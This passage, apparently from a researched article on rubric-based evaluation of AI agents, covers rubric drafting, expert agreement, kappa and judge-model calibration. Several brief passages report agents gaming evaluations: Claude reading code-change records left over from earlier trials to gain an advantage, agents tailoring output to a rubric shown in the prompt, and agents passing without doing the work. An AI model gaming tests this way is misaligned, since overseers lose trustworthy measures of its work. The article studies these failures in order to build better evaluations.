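| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

The gap was about 27 points for most of the judges, and extra computation did not close it. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per request, well above the 58.0% it managed with a full generated rubric. (Even with human rubrics the judges stayed around 85% at best, partly because they misapplied criteria.)

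One user asked for code that converts database queries from one system to another and handles "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required an answer to admit this and define what it would cover. The generated rubric required the code to handle "all the cases" and to use particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest one.

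Several features of the test make the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, which is why some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The requests also called for single answers rather than long agent tasks, and newer models have since overtaken all the judges. The gap was about the same for the weakest judge and GPT-5.1, so better models may not close it on their own, but results from March 2026 can't show what current models can do.

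Parts of the human standard are also open to dispute. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. One answer assumed 3% and did the calculation, but it lost because the human rubric required asking for the rate. Many users would have preferred the calculation. The paper also counts a generated criterion as a "hallucination" if it matches nothing on the human list, and more than half the criteria from every method tested had no match. Some were surely irrelevant, but others may have been reasonable points that the annotators left out.

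RubricBench is evidence that careful outsiders wrote much better criteria than the models did, but it does not show that the owner of a task must write the rubric. That puts it closer to the suppliers' case than to Husain and Shankar's. Its nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students who had never met the people behind the requests. Two of them wrote each rubric independently, a senior reviewer merged the versions, and the team tested some of the rubrics on other answers.

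### Requests that an agent should refuse

Generated rubrics did especially badly on the safety requests in RubricBench. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct response in 25.3% of the safety pairs when it used generated criteria and in 91.3% when it used human-written criteria, which spelled out when to refuse.

Yehudai and colleagues found the same fault in agent tasks. Their tool has a judge model write a rubric from the task description and then check the transcript against it. They compared some of these rubrics with the benchmarks' own criteria. On tau-bench, where the agent should refuse many customers' requests, the generated rubrics rewarded it for doing what the customer asked. If a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, the judge model can't tell from the request alone that the airline forbids it.

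On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as online shopping, the generated rubrics described the right steps but missed the side conditions. A rubric might check that the agent had read the shopping list, filled the basket and paid. The benchmark's own tests also checked that there was exactly one new order and that no saved address had changed.

Yehudai and colleagues then measured how well the rubric scores predicted whether a trial passed the benchmark. They used the probability that a successful trial gets a higher score than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-5 as the judge, it was 0.828 on AppWorld, 0.597 on tau-bench's airline tasks and 0.524 on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks may account for part of the shortfall. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench tests require things that are not in the issue, so a rubric written from the issue could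 not cover them.

In the tau-bench failure, the generator was not given the airline's written policy. With it, a model might well have produced the right criteria, so the failure does not necessarily show that a model cannot write the rubric. The airline would have to supply the policy only once for all fifty tasks, but someone still has to know that it matters and keep it up to date.

### Better generated rubrics

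Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried to improve generated rubrics by testing them on answers. Their method starts with sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. A model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria best separate the two sets of answers. For each criterion *c* it calculates

edge(*c*) = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

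If four of five strong briefings and one of three weak ones state the deadline correctly, the criterion's edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A negative edge suggests that a criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The next stage is meant to find gaps in the rubric. One model writes a deliberately bad answer with defects the rubric might not cover. A second model, which has not seen the rubric, lists the answer's defects, and any that the rubric does not cover become new criteria. Another step does the same with an answer written to satisfy every criterion, to find what a good answer would still need. Finally, the method removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could meet.

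Tkachenko and colleagues used generated and expert rubrics to rank answers from eight models on four benchmarks, including HealthBench and PRBench. The average correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.359 for a single draft and 0.428 after two rounds of the full method. The best rival method reached 0.393. Much of the first round's improvement came from the deliberately bad answers, which raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. Like the participants in the EvalGen study, the model generating the rubrics wrote better criteria when it had outputs to work from.

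The generated rubrics were also useful in training. After training on them, a small model scored 20.5% higher on unseen questions from HealthBench, a test whose criteria physicians wrote.

Still, 0.428 is far from agreement, even though two experts' rubrics would not rank answers identically either. On RubricBench, the method picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, only half a percentage point better than a coding agent that could build the rubric however it liked. Unlike the original study's scoring, this scoring left out pairs with nearly equal scores, but the result is far below what the judges achieved with human rubrics. GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, so a stronger model might do better.

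The method also has no access to private information. If neither model's briefings mention the plan to close the laboratory, no criterion about the plan will distinguish the models, and none of the probing steps can suggest one. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the result. Their employer, Handshake AI, recruits such experts, although the paper's main claim is that companies will need much less of the experts' time.

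### Rubrics that evolve from users' corrections

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) instead got the criteria from people as those people worked with an agent. Thirty people did 20 tasks each. Half of them, doctoral students in computer science, produced abstracts for research papers, and the other half produced charts. For each task, a model drafted criteria, and the user corrected the agent's work by sending messages, changing its plan or editing the file. After each round, the model turned these corrections into new criteria, which the user could also change.

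Wang and colleagues then used different rubrics to grade the agent's first attempts, which they knew were imperfect because users had later revised them. Under rubrics written by a model alone, the abstracts averaged 98.3% and the charts 88.7%. Under the evolved rubrics, the averages were 82.3% and 66.4%, so the evolved rubrics caught far more faults. They also caught a similar share of faults in the abstracts to rubrics written by people alone, and 17.9% more in the charts. The users' final versions scored high on all three kinds of rubric, which suggests that the evolved ones were not simply harsher.

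The comparison favours the evolved rubrics in two ways, however. The human-only rubrics were general, with one list for all abstracts or all charts, whereas the evolved rubrics were specific to each task. And the evolved criteria came from users' corrections to the very attempts that the study then graded, so it would be surprising if they had missed the faults. A fairer test would grade new attempts by another agent. The researchers also suspect that the people who wrote the chart rubrics were less expert and less motivated than the doctoral students, which may be why human rubrics held up only on the abstracts. (One of the researchers works at Handshake AI, whose network supplied the participants for the chart tasks.)

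The study also gives a rough idea of how much of a standard users share. Wang and colleagues counted a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the other users' rubrics for the same task covered it. By this count, 67.9% of the criteria for abstracts and 70.7% of those for charts were shared, and the rest were personal. For instance, some users wanted error bars and significance tests on a chart, while others cared more about how the code produced it.

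If these figures carried over to other work, a supplier could write about two thirds of a rubric without meeting the client. The figures probably overstate the overlap, because every user started from model-drafted criteria, and any that nobody bothered to delete would count as shared. Counting also gives every criterion equal weight. "Takes account of the plan to close the laboratory" would be one criterion in fifteen, but a briefing that failed it would be useless.

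### What is left for the owner of the task

These studies suggest that a company still needs input from the head of purchasing, who will use the work, but that she doesn't have to write the criteria from scratch. A model or a supplier can draft the shared criteria, and much of what those criteria leave out may already be written down in a stock policy, board minutes or her comments on earlier briefings. A model with access to those documents could find the plan to close the laboratory without asking her.

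Documents cannot settle every question about what counts as correct. If the finance director wants a briefing to focus on cost and the laboratory manager wants it to focus on deliveries, a model can describe the conflict, but someone with authority has to resolve it. The same is true of deciding how much risk the company will accept from an agent that occasionally invents a term.

The cheapest way for the company to consult her is to show her a draft rubric and ask for approval. This is also the way most likely to miss something, because she can easily spot a wrong criterion but has to think of a missing one herself. The EvalGen participants mostly liked the model's suggestions, yet many changed their criteria once they began grading.

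Having her correct actual briefings is slower but provides more information. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's success rate was 3.0 points higher on abstracts and 7.6 points higher on charts when it learned from everything users did rather than from their messages alone. Users evidently fixed things in the file that they never mentioned.

Only some of what she reveals this way will carry over to the next contract. The agents in that study picked up about 70% of users' requirements on terminology and surface form, but only a little over 40% of those on how to frame the problem and how specific to be, which depend more on the case. She may have to explain only once that she wants the deadline in the first line, but she will mention the plan to close the laboratory only when a briefing recommends renewal and she is there to object.

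## How teams write, test and maintain rubrics

Most practical advice on rubrics begins with the agent's mistakes, because people reveal more of their standard when they correct an agent's work than when they approve a list of criteria. The team then writes tasks and criteria, checks whether experts apply the criteria in the same way, and checks whether a judge model agrees with the experts. Each check exposes faults in the earlier work, so the team usually has to revise it at least once.

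### Collecting failures and reading transcripts

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. That is enough at first because each change to a new agent tends to have a large effect. A team can find these failures through the checks its developers already do by hand, its list of known bugs and complaints to customer support. If it invents tasks instead, it may test for mistakes its agent never makes. Waiting too long to write the tasks also causes problems, because the team then has to work out what counts as success from a product already in use.

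The tasks should also include cases where the agent should not show the behavior being tested. When Anthropic built tests of web search for Claude, it included both questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer from memory. A team that tests only for missed searches can end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

A finished output often doesn't show why it went wrong, so someone has to read the transcripts. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a method they adapted from qualitative research. A domain expert reads transcripts and writes free-form notes on what went wrong (*open coding*). She focuses on the first failure in each transcript, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. She then groups the notes into categories and counts them (*axial coding*). They recommend that she read at least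 30 transcripts before seeing any suggestions from an agent. The agent can then search a pool of about 100 varied transcripts for similar failures, and she accepts or rejects what it finds. She stops when new transcripts no longer add or change categories.

Suppose the company has used an agent for several months to write briefings on all its supply contracts. The head of purchasing notes that one briefing gives the wrong price cap and another gives the wrong delivery terms. The transcripts show that both errors have the same source, because in each case the agent never opened the later amendments. If the company groups errors by cause, failure to open amendments may turn out to be the agent's most common problem.

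Lau and colleagues used a version of this method on the banking tasks in BankerToolBench. A language model found the earliest clear mistake in each failed transcript, people helped to sort the descriptions into categories, and a model then classified every failure. For an agent built on GPT-5.4, 41% of the failures began with faulty code or spreadsheet formulas, 27% with bad financial reasoning, 18% with giving up on a search for data and 13% with made-up figures. In one case the agent had to build a spreadsheet model of a merger. It wrote a function for inserting formulas, never used it, and filled the sheet with fixed numbers. A banker who changed the purchase price would have seen nothing else change, a flaw that someone looking only at the numbers could easily miss.

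The categories a model produces need checking too. When ChatGPT grouped a set of notes during a class in Husain and Shankar's course, it left out the category "Did not invoke tool" (Bakshi, 2025, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*). The course therefore has people assign each note to a category by hand, so that they notice when a note fits no category.

In the AI Evals FAQ entry *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), Husain and Shankar suggest that a team should, at a minimum, spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. That allows 36 to 90 seconds per output, which may be enough for a chatbot's reply but not for a two-page briefing and the transcript of the agent's work. They report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. A team that writes a rubric without reading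 outputs has to guess which faults matter.

### One expert or a panel

For most small and medium-sized companies, the AI Evals FAQ's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends giving one expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say on what counts as a failure. For a tool that analyses legal documents, this could be a lawyer. Other people can still comment. If a company seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, the FAQ suggests that its product's scope may be too broad.

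Hiring one expert costs less than hiring several, and she doesn't have to negotiate labels with anyone. But no one else can catch her mistakes, and her labels will look consistent even if most of her colleagues would disagree with them. A team that hired only one of the three psychiatrists described earlier would not have learned that the other two graded differently.

A panel exposes such differences, but it takes more time and may settle on a compromise that none of its members believes in. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that similar experts may agree closely because they share the same biases. For example, five buyers from one department might all forget to ask how a late delivery affects the laboratory.

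For the contract briefing, the head of purchasing can decide alone what counts as correct, while a second buyer grades a sample of the briefings to catch her mistakes and test whether her written criteria make sense to someone else. Public benchmark developers lack her authority, so they have more reason to use a panel and publish where its members disagree.

The person who decides whether an agent succeeded needs to see results they can judge. The AI Evals FAQ's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* recommends asking a domain expert whether the agent made an appointment, rather than whether its tool call succeeded, and showing the expert the confirmation or database entry next to the transcript. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the evaluation software, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks. The company also encourages salespeople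 and customer-support staff to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent. An evaluation without a clear owner goes out of date as the product changes.

### Writing the task and a reference solution

Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves. If they can't, the team should rewrite the task before blaming the agent. One person can still make the final decision, because the second expert is there to test the wording.

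Anthropic also wants the instructions to make clear everything the grader checks. Some Terminal-Bench tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. Likewise, if the head of purchasing wants the notice deadline in the first line of the briefing, the instructions have to include that requirement.

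It is harder to decide how far to take this rule. Lau and colleagues left the choice of method and assumptions to the agent, because senior bankers do the same with their juniors. When they added separate guidance on banking conventions and on layout to the instructions, each raised scores substantially. They attribute this to the models lacking knowledge that bankers have. But the result also means that agents lost some marks over conventions that the original instructions did not state. Whether that is fair depends on what the evaluation is for. It should test whether an agent knows the conventions if a bank wants to replace the juniors' work, but state them in the instructions if the bank is willing to write longer ones.

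Telling an agent what a task requires is different from showing it the grading rubric. In Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing coding agents, the developer Waldek Mastykarz describes teams that put their rubric in the same prompt as the task. Their agents then tailored their output to the rubric, so the scores no longer showed how the agents would handle an ordinary request.

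The team also needs a reference solution that proves the task is possible and passes the grader. Producing one can be slow, since some of the banking tasks took a banker up to 21 hours. But without one, the team may not discover a missing document or an impossible request until every agent has failed.

To check whether a grader is too narrow, the team needs a second good answer that looks quite different from the reference solution. If the reference briefing recommends renewal, for example, the second could recommend giving notice. To check whether the grader is too lenient, the team can submit a deliberately bad briefing. If it passes, the team has found a false pass before an agent does.

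### Drafting the criteria

Descript makes video-editing software with an agent that edits for the user. According to Anthropic, its team defined a successful edit by three requirements: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Each requirement needs different evidence. If a user asks the agent to cut the pauses from an interview, a program could check that the rest of the project is intact and that the long silences are gone, but deciding whether the conversation still sounds natural takes judgment.

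Descript's staff first graded by hand and later moved to judge models, using criteria that the product team wrote and people periodically checked. They run one set of tests to measure quality and another to catch old faults that return. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, which summarizes a conference talk by the Descript engineers Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), describes how the company replays real users' projects and gets results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of changing models.

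A grader needs more definite criteria than "Do it well," which only gives a team something to think about. Microsoft's example of a vague criterion is "The code should use proper error handling." The rewritten version requires the program to retry after a network failure, waiting longer each time, and to report its own errors with their original codes. Microsoft also defines when each check passes, when it fails and when to skip it because it does not apply. For example, a grader should skip "names a target price for the renewal" if the briefing recommends leaving the supplier. Without that option, a judge model has to grade something that isn't there. Microsoft cautions against skipping a check merely because it is hard to apply.

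*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer set of rules for a language model that drafts rubrics for training other agents. Each criterion should test one thing and contain all the information the grader needs. A single mistake should not make an agent fail two criteria. Results should come before behaviour, and the writer should be able to describe what a bad attempt would look like. One example replaces "thorough" with a requirement that the agent check every page of results until it receives an empty one.

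Applied to the contract briefing, this advice might produce the following changes.

| Vague criterion | Checkable version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents thoroughly | States the cap on price rises as amended, not as it stood in the original contract | A result that requires careful reading replaces a description of the reading |
| Is accurate and well sourced | (a) Every price matches an invoice in the folder. (b) Every contract term comes with its clause number | Two requirements become two criteria |
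| Deals properly with late deliveries | States the share of deliveries in the past two years that arrived late, to within one percentage point | A number replaces "properly" |

The last of these no longer captures what the head of purchasing meant. Suppose 6% of deliveries were late, and all the late ones contained the one chemical the laboratory can't work without. One briefing gives the 6% figure and calls the supplier reliable. Another gives no percentage but explains that the laboratory had to stop work three times. Under the new criterion, the first briefing passes and the second fails, although the second is far more useful. Two buyers would agree on both verdicts, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the problem.

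A better version would require the briefing to explain how late deliveries have affected the laboratory's work. This leaves more to the grader's judgment but keeps the criterion's purpose. A team can check whether new wording has lost that purpose by grading the same few briefings under both wordings and reading the ones whose verdicts change. Microsoft's precise version has a similar weakness. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, retrying may charge the customer twice, so a careful programmer might leave out the retry and fail the check.

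Anthropic prefers to grade an agent's results rather than the steps it took to reach them. Its engineers found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly found valid approaches that nobody had expected. They also recommend giving partial credit, as PaperBench does.

All this advice comes from experience. Gandhi and colleagues compared ways of training agents, but they did not compare rubrics written with and without their rules. Microsoft reports no experiment on its wording.

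### How bankers wrote the criteria for BankerToolBench

This work can take a lot of organisation when a rubric has to serve many users, as with the banking benchmark. The bankers who wrote the benchmark had at least two years of investment banking experience, and 3.4 years on average. Each had to pass an assessment and complete a day of training in writing rubrics.

Early in the project, committees of bankers reviewed deliverables and tried to draft criteria. They struggled to agree quickly, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers three aids: criteria drafted by a language model, target weights for each category, and templates in which a banker only had to fill in a key figure. These made the rubrics more uniform, although some of that uniformity reflects decisions by the project's leaders and senior bankers rather than agreement among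 the writers.

In the final process, one banker wrote a task based on a job they had once done, completed it, looked at an AI agent's attempt and then drafted the rubric. A second, experienced banker reviewed everything and sent it back until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then reviewed the package, and either could reject it. Before each human review, a language model checked for problems such as duplicate criteria and criteria that combined several requirements. The finished rubrics average 150 criteria per task.

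This process is closer to one author with several critics than to a voting panel. The author could see an agent's mistakes before writing the criteria, and the reviewers checked that the criteria were not fitted too closely to one agent's output.

### Independent grading and Cohen's kappa

Once a rubric is drafted, at least two experts should grade the same outputs independently. If they grade together, the more confident one may sway the other, and vague wording will go unnoticed. Each should also write down the reason for each grade. Willison (2024) passes on Husain's advice that an expert's critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, which also makes it usable as an example for a judge model.

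In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for a benchmark of 129 coding tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions. Two people independently scored each piece of work from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities and gave their evidence. A third read both sets of reasons, examined the work and assigned the final score. The written reasons help a team identify which of the causes described earlier led to a disagreement, and so whether rewording the rubric would help. A team that relies on one grader's scores may train its judge model to copy that grader's mistakes.

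The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can look impressive when nearly everything passes, because two graders who passed almost every briefing at random would also match most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives a pass. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

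Suppose two buyers grade 100 briefings on two criteria.

| | Recommendation follows from the evidence | No invented contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 78 |
| Both fail | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first buyer passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second buyer passes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

For the recommendation, each buyer passes half the briefings, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. For invented terms, the most serious fault, each buyer passes 88%, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79, and kappa falls to about 0.05. Although the buyers agree on invented terms in 80% of briefings, both reported one in only two of the 22 briefings where at least one buyer did.

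Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh when one verdict is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that James describes, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.75 for the same marks on invented terms. Looking at the counts is therefore safer than relying on one number. James also notes that labels such as "substantial" agreement have no universally accepted thresholds, and recommends reporting a confidence interval. By a standard approximation, the kappa of 0.60 has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.76 with 100 briefings. With 20 briefings, the interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.95, too wide to distinguish weak agreement from near-perfect agreement.

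### Agreement on the wrong thing

Kappa measures how consistently graders apply a criterion, not whether the criterion is worth applying, as the example of the 6% figure shows.

To find out whether a rubric measures the right thing, a team has to compare its scores with something outside the rubric. Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers how close AI-generated deliverables were to something they would send to their boss. Work that scored at least 80% on the rubric was 3.35 times as likely as other work to get one of the top two ratings. Work that one banker gave a top-two rating was 3.68 times as likely as other work to get one from another banker. The rubric predicted a banker's opinion nearly as well as another banker's opinion did. However, Lau and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it worked best on these same ratings, so it would probably predict new ratings less well.

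They also had bankers choose between pairs of deliverables without knowing which model had produced them. When one model was much stronger than the other, the deliverable the bankers preferred overall scored higher on the rubric 97.8% of the time. When the models were closely matched, the figure was 75.9%.

Some of these differences may be the bankers' mistakes. When the researchers asked them about points they might have forgotten, many admitted that they had not checked whether key numbers in a spreadsheet came from formulas, which is essential in their profession. A detailed rubric can remind experts of things they care about but overlook when they form a general impression. So an expert's overall judgment is a useful check on the rubric, but when the two disagree, the judgment can be wrong.

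Higher scores on the rubric itself are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues gave feedback based on their rubric to 19 combinations of model and software, and scores on the revised work rose by an average of 10 percentage points. This shows that agents can act on the feedback, but not that users would prefer the revised work, because the feedback and the scores came from the same rubric.

### Calibrating a judge model

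Teams that want to run an evaluation frequently usually give the agreed criteria to a judge model. Anthropic recommends grading each quality, such as accuracy or tone, in a separate judge call. It also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, because it may otherwise invent a reason for its verdict. Someone then has to review the "Unknown" answers, which often indicate a missing document or an unclear criterion.

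Microsoft advises testing the judge on 5 to 10 outputs whose correct verdicts the team already knows. The outputs should come from real agents, which do things that people wouldn't think to invent. Husain and Shankar ask for far more, at least a hundred labelled examples. Ten outputs can expose a badly worded criterion, but they are too few to establish the judge's error rate. A judge that is right 80% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in nine.

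The team should also run the judge several times on the same output. If the verdict changes, Microsoft recommends making the criterion more specific before trying a stronger model. If neither the judge nor the agent has information about how a company's software works, the same wrong assumptions may lead the agent to write incorrect code and the judge to approve it, so the criterion has to describe correct use of the software.

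Microsoft's evaluation platform produced bad data for a week at a time because of two faults in its judge. The judge could not reliably tell whether a program used the latest version of a component, and it made mistakes when adding up scores. Rewording its instructions did not fix the version checks. The developers moved both jobs into ordinary code and had the judge give only individual verdicts with evidence.

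Criteria that work for people may not work for a model. Shi and colleagues first revised their rubric until human graders agreed closely, then gave it to a model judge, whose scores did not match the human ones well enough. They rewrote the judge's instructions over several more rounds, keeping the human scores fixed, and the judge eventually matched human levels of agreement on several of the 11 qualities. If the human scores could change, a team could improve agreement by moving them towards the judge's. A team should also hold back some graded outputs for a final test, because the instructions may fit only the examples used to revise them.

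For BankerToolBench, two bankers independently graded agents' work on 13 tasks using 1,356 criteria in total, and a third settled their disagreements. Lau and colleagues compared the resulting labels with those of their automated verifier, a judge model that can open files and run code.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two bankers with each other | 84.6% | 0.692 |
| First banker with the final labels | 90.9% | 0.815 |
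| Second banker with the final labels | 85.8% | 0.717 |
| Verifier with the final labels | 88.2% | 0.756 |

Lau and colleagues point out that the verifier agreed with the final labels more often than the bankers agreed with each other. That comparison favours the verifier, because labels that three people have worked on should contain fewer mistakes than one banker's. When everyone is compared with the final labels, the verifier ranks between the two bankers, but this favours the bankers, whose own verdicts helped determine the labels. Either way, the verifier did about as well as a second human grader. It cost about 50 cents and took seven minutes per task. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge raised accuracy only to 89.5% and increased the cost to $2.72.

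The average does not show that the verifier tended to be lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the final labels marked as failed, but failed only 6.7% of those marked as passed. Under the error formula given earlier, an agent that met half the criteria would appear to meet 56%. On criteria about following instructions, the verifier passed 39.6% of those marked as failed, so a bank that cared mainly about whether an agent followed its instructions should not rely on the overall figure of 88.2%.

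*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents show in their behaviour, found a similar tendency. Psychologists and a judge model gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common kind of disagreement, the psychologists gave a partly met criterion one point out of two and the model gave it both.

Judges can also be too harsh. Eve, which makes software for law firms, reports in *the eval harness behind our voice agent* that half of its first apparent gain in quality came from correcting a scorer that had flagged good calls as bad. A team that changes its agent and its judge at the same time could easily credit the whole gain to the agent.

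### Running trials and revising

Microsoft finds that five runs are usually enough to tell whether an agent reliably passes a task, reliably fails it or does neither. If an agent passes five times out of five with a new tool and once out of five without it, the tool probably helps. A difference of three passes to two could easily be chance. The right measure of success also depends on how the agent will be used. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The second figure is more relevant for a service that customers expect to work every time.

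Each trial has to start in a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier trials. Microsoft warns that even a folder name containing "test" or a cloud provider's name may influence what an agent does.

The team then reads the transcripts behind the disputed verdicts. Anthropic says failures should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. If a failure seems unfair, the fault may lie in the task, the criterion or the judge, and each needs a different repair. A team that changes the agent before checking these can spend weeks trying to fix an agent that was working correctly. The team should also read some of the passing transcripts to catch false passes.

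Teams can turn new failures into new tasks without writing a long rubric. Eve uses a real call up to the point just before one of the agent's replies, then has the new version of the agent continue from there. The person who confirmed the original failure writes a one-line rule for the judge, such as "do not reconfirm contact details before the transfer". The rule is quick to write because it has to fit only one moment in one call, and it keeps the judgment of someone who knew what had gone wrong. But these rules cover only failures that have already happened.

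Old tasks become less useful as agents improve. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new evaluation to measure those gains. A task that every agent passes no longer helps a team choose between agents, but the team can still use it to check whether a fault has returned.

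Agents fail some criteria in a rubric far more often than others. In early trials of one of Gandhi and colleagues' rubrics, which has 21 criteria, failure rates ranged from 2.8% for using only permitted tools to 81.8% for protecting passwords and other secrets. For training, they ignore any criterion that every attempt in a group passes, because it can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A company deciding whether to trust an agent should keep such a criterion if a single failure would be serious, because an agent that has never invented a contract term, for example, might start doing so after its next update.

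Microsoft recommends recalibrating whenever the team changes a criterion, the judge model, the software around that model or how work is presented to the judge. The team can reuse its human-graded outputs for this unless a criterion's meaning has changed, since the experts graded those outputs using the old meaning.

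## Whether specification is the main bottleneck

A team can write good criteria and still get wrong scores. The judge model may misapply the criteria, the agent may have seen the answers in training, or it may find a way to pass without doing the work. Teams may also know well enough what good work looks like but be unable to pay enough experts to check it. Any of these could be a bigger obstacle than specification.

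One way to compare the problems that could make scores wrong is to imagine solving one completely and leaving the others alone. If the scores would then be right, that problem was the bottleneck. The same test applies to specification, since a perfect rubric would help little if the judge couldn't follow it.

### Judge models that misapply a good rubric

Chen and colleagues treat writing a good rubric and applying it faithfully as separate problems. There is plenty of evidence that judge models have difficulty applying rubrics faithfully.

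*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the responses the same. A judge that follows the criteria should usually reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another. These figures may overstate how often the judge failed to follow the criteria. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and may have made mistakes, and a reversed criterion doesn't always call for a new verdict. For example, a briefing that never mentions the price-rise clause fails both "explains the clause correctly" and "explains the clause incorrectly".

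Smaller changes can also affect a judge's scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but left the descriptions alone, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5. They converted the scores back and compared them with the originals, using a repeat run to allow for the judge's ordinary inconsistency. The reversal affected every judge, some much more than others. Rewording the instructions can also change a verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini usually preferred the same answer under two equivalent prompts on only seven of the ten questions, though this was a very small test of an old model. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures the same kind of instability on 880 items. A judge that repeats the same wrong verdict under both wordings still gets full marks, so a high score doesn't show that the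 judge is good.

Some of this instability comes from the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that turns a rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the scores statistically. The method made GPT-4o-mini less sensitive to rewording and reordering, but its advantage over other methods was smaller when the original rubric was already short and clear.

Taking the majority verdict of several judges reduces the remaining errors only if the judges don't all make the same ones. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of verdicts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%, but if all three are wrong about the same outputs, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

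Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found something much closer to the second case. They gave 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion to three language models and two "decision models", which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the mistakes that one classifier, Jev, made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the mistakes. Passing the classifiers' doubtful cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

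But these shared errors may not all come from the judges. On six of the seven sets of outputs graded in levels, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. The raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges used the researchers' version of the rubric. If the raters habitually forgave small mistakes and nobody wrote that down, the rubric would be incomplete, and every judge using it would be too harsh in the same places. Noisy human labels could also explain part of the pattern.

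More elaborate grading software doesn't seem to help. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended answers that experts had already scored. The simplest, a single prompt containing the rubric, produced scores 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' than the baseline graders did. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods, which is in tension with Anthropic's advice to grade each quality in a separate model call. In several cases the single prompt also matched or beat human graders for less than a thousandth of the cost. But those human graders were non-experts in a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues still want benchmark developers to check their graders against experts.

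An evaluation can be wrong even when the grader applies the standard perfectly. A computer runs a software test exactly as written, yet the audits of SWE-bench and its successor still found many broken tasks. Similarly, a flawless judge model would pass a contract briefing that doesn't account for the plan to close the laboratory if the rubric doesn't account for it either.

Switching to human criteria cut GPT-5.1's error rate on RubricBench by more than half, but this was not enough to make its verdicts reliable.

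### Solutions that a model has already seen

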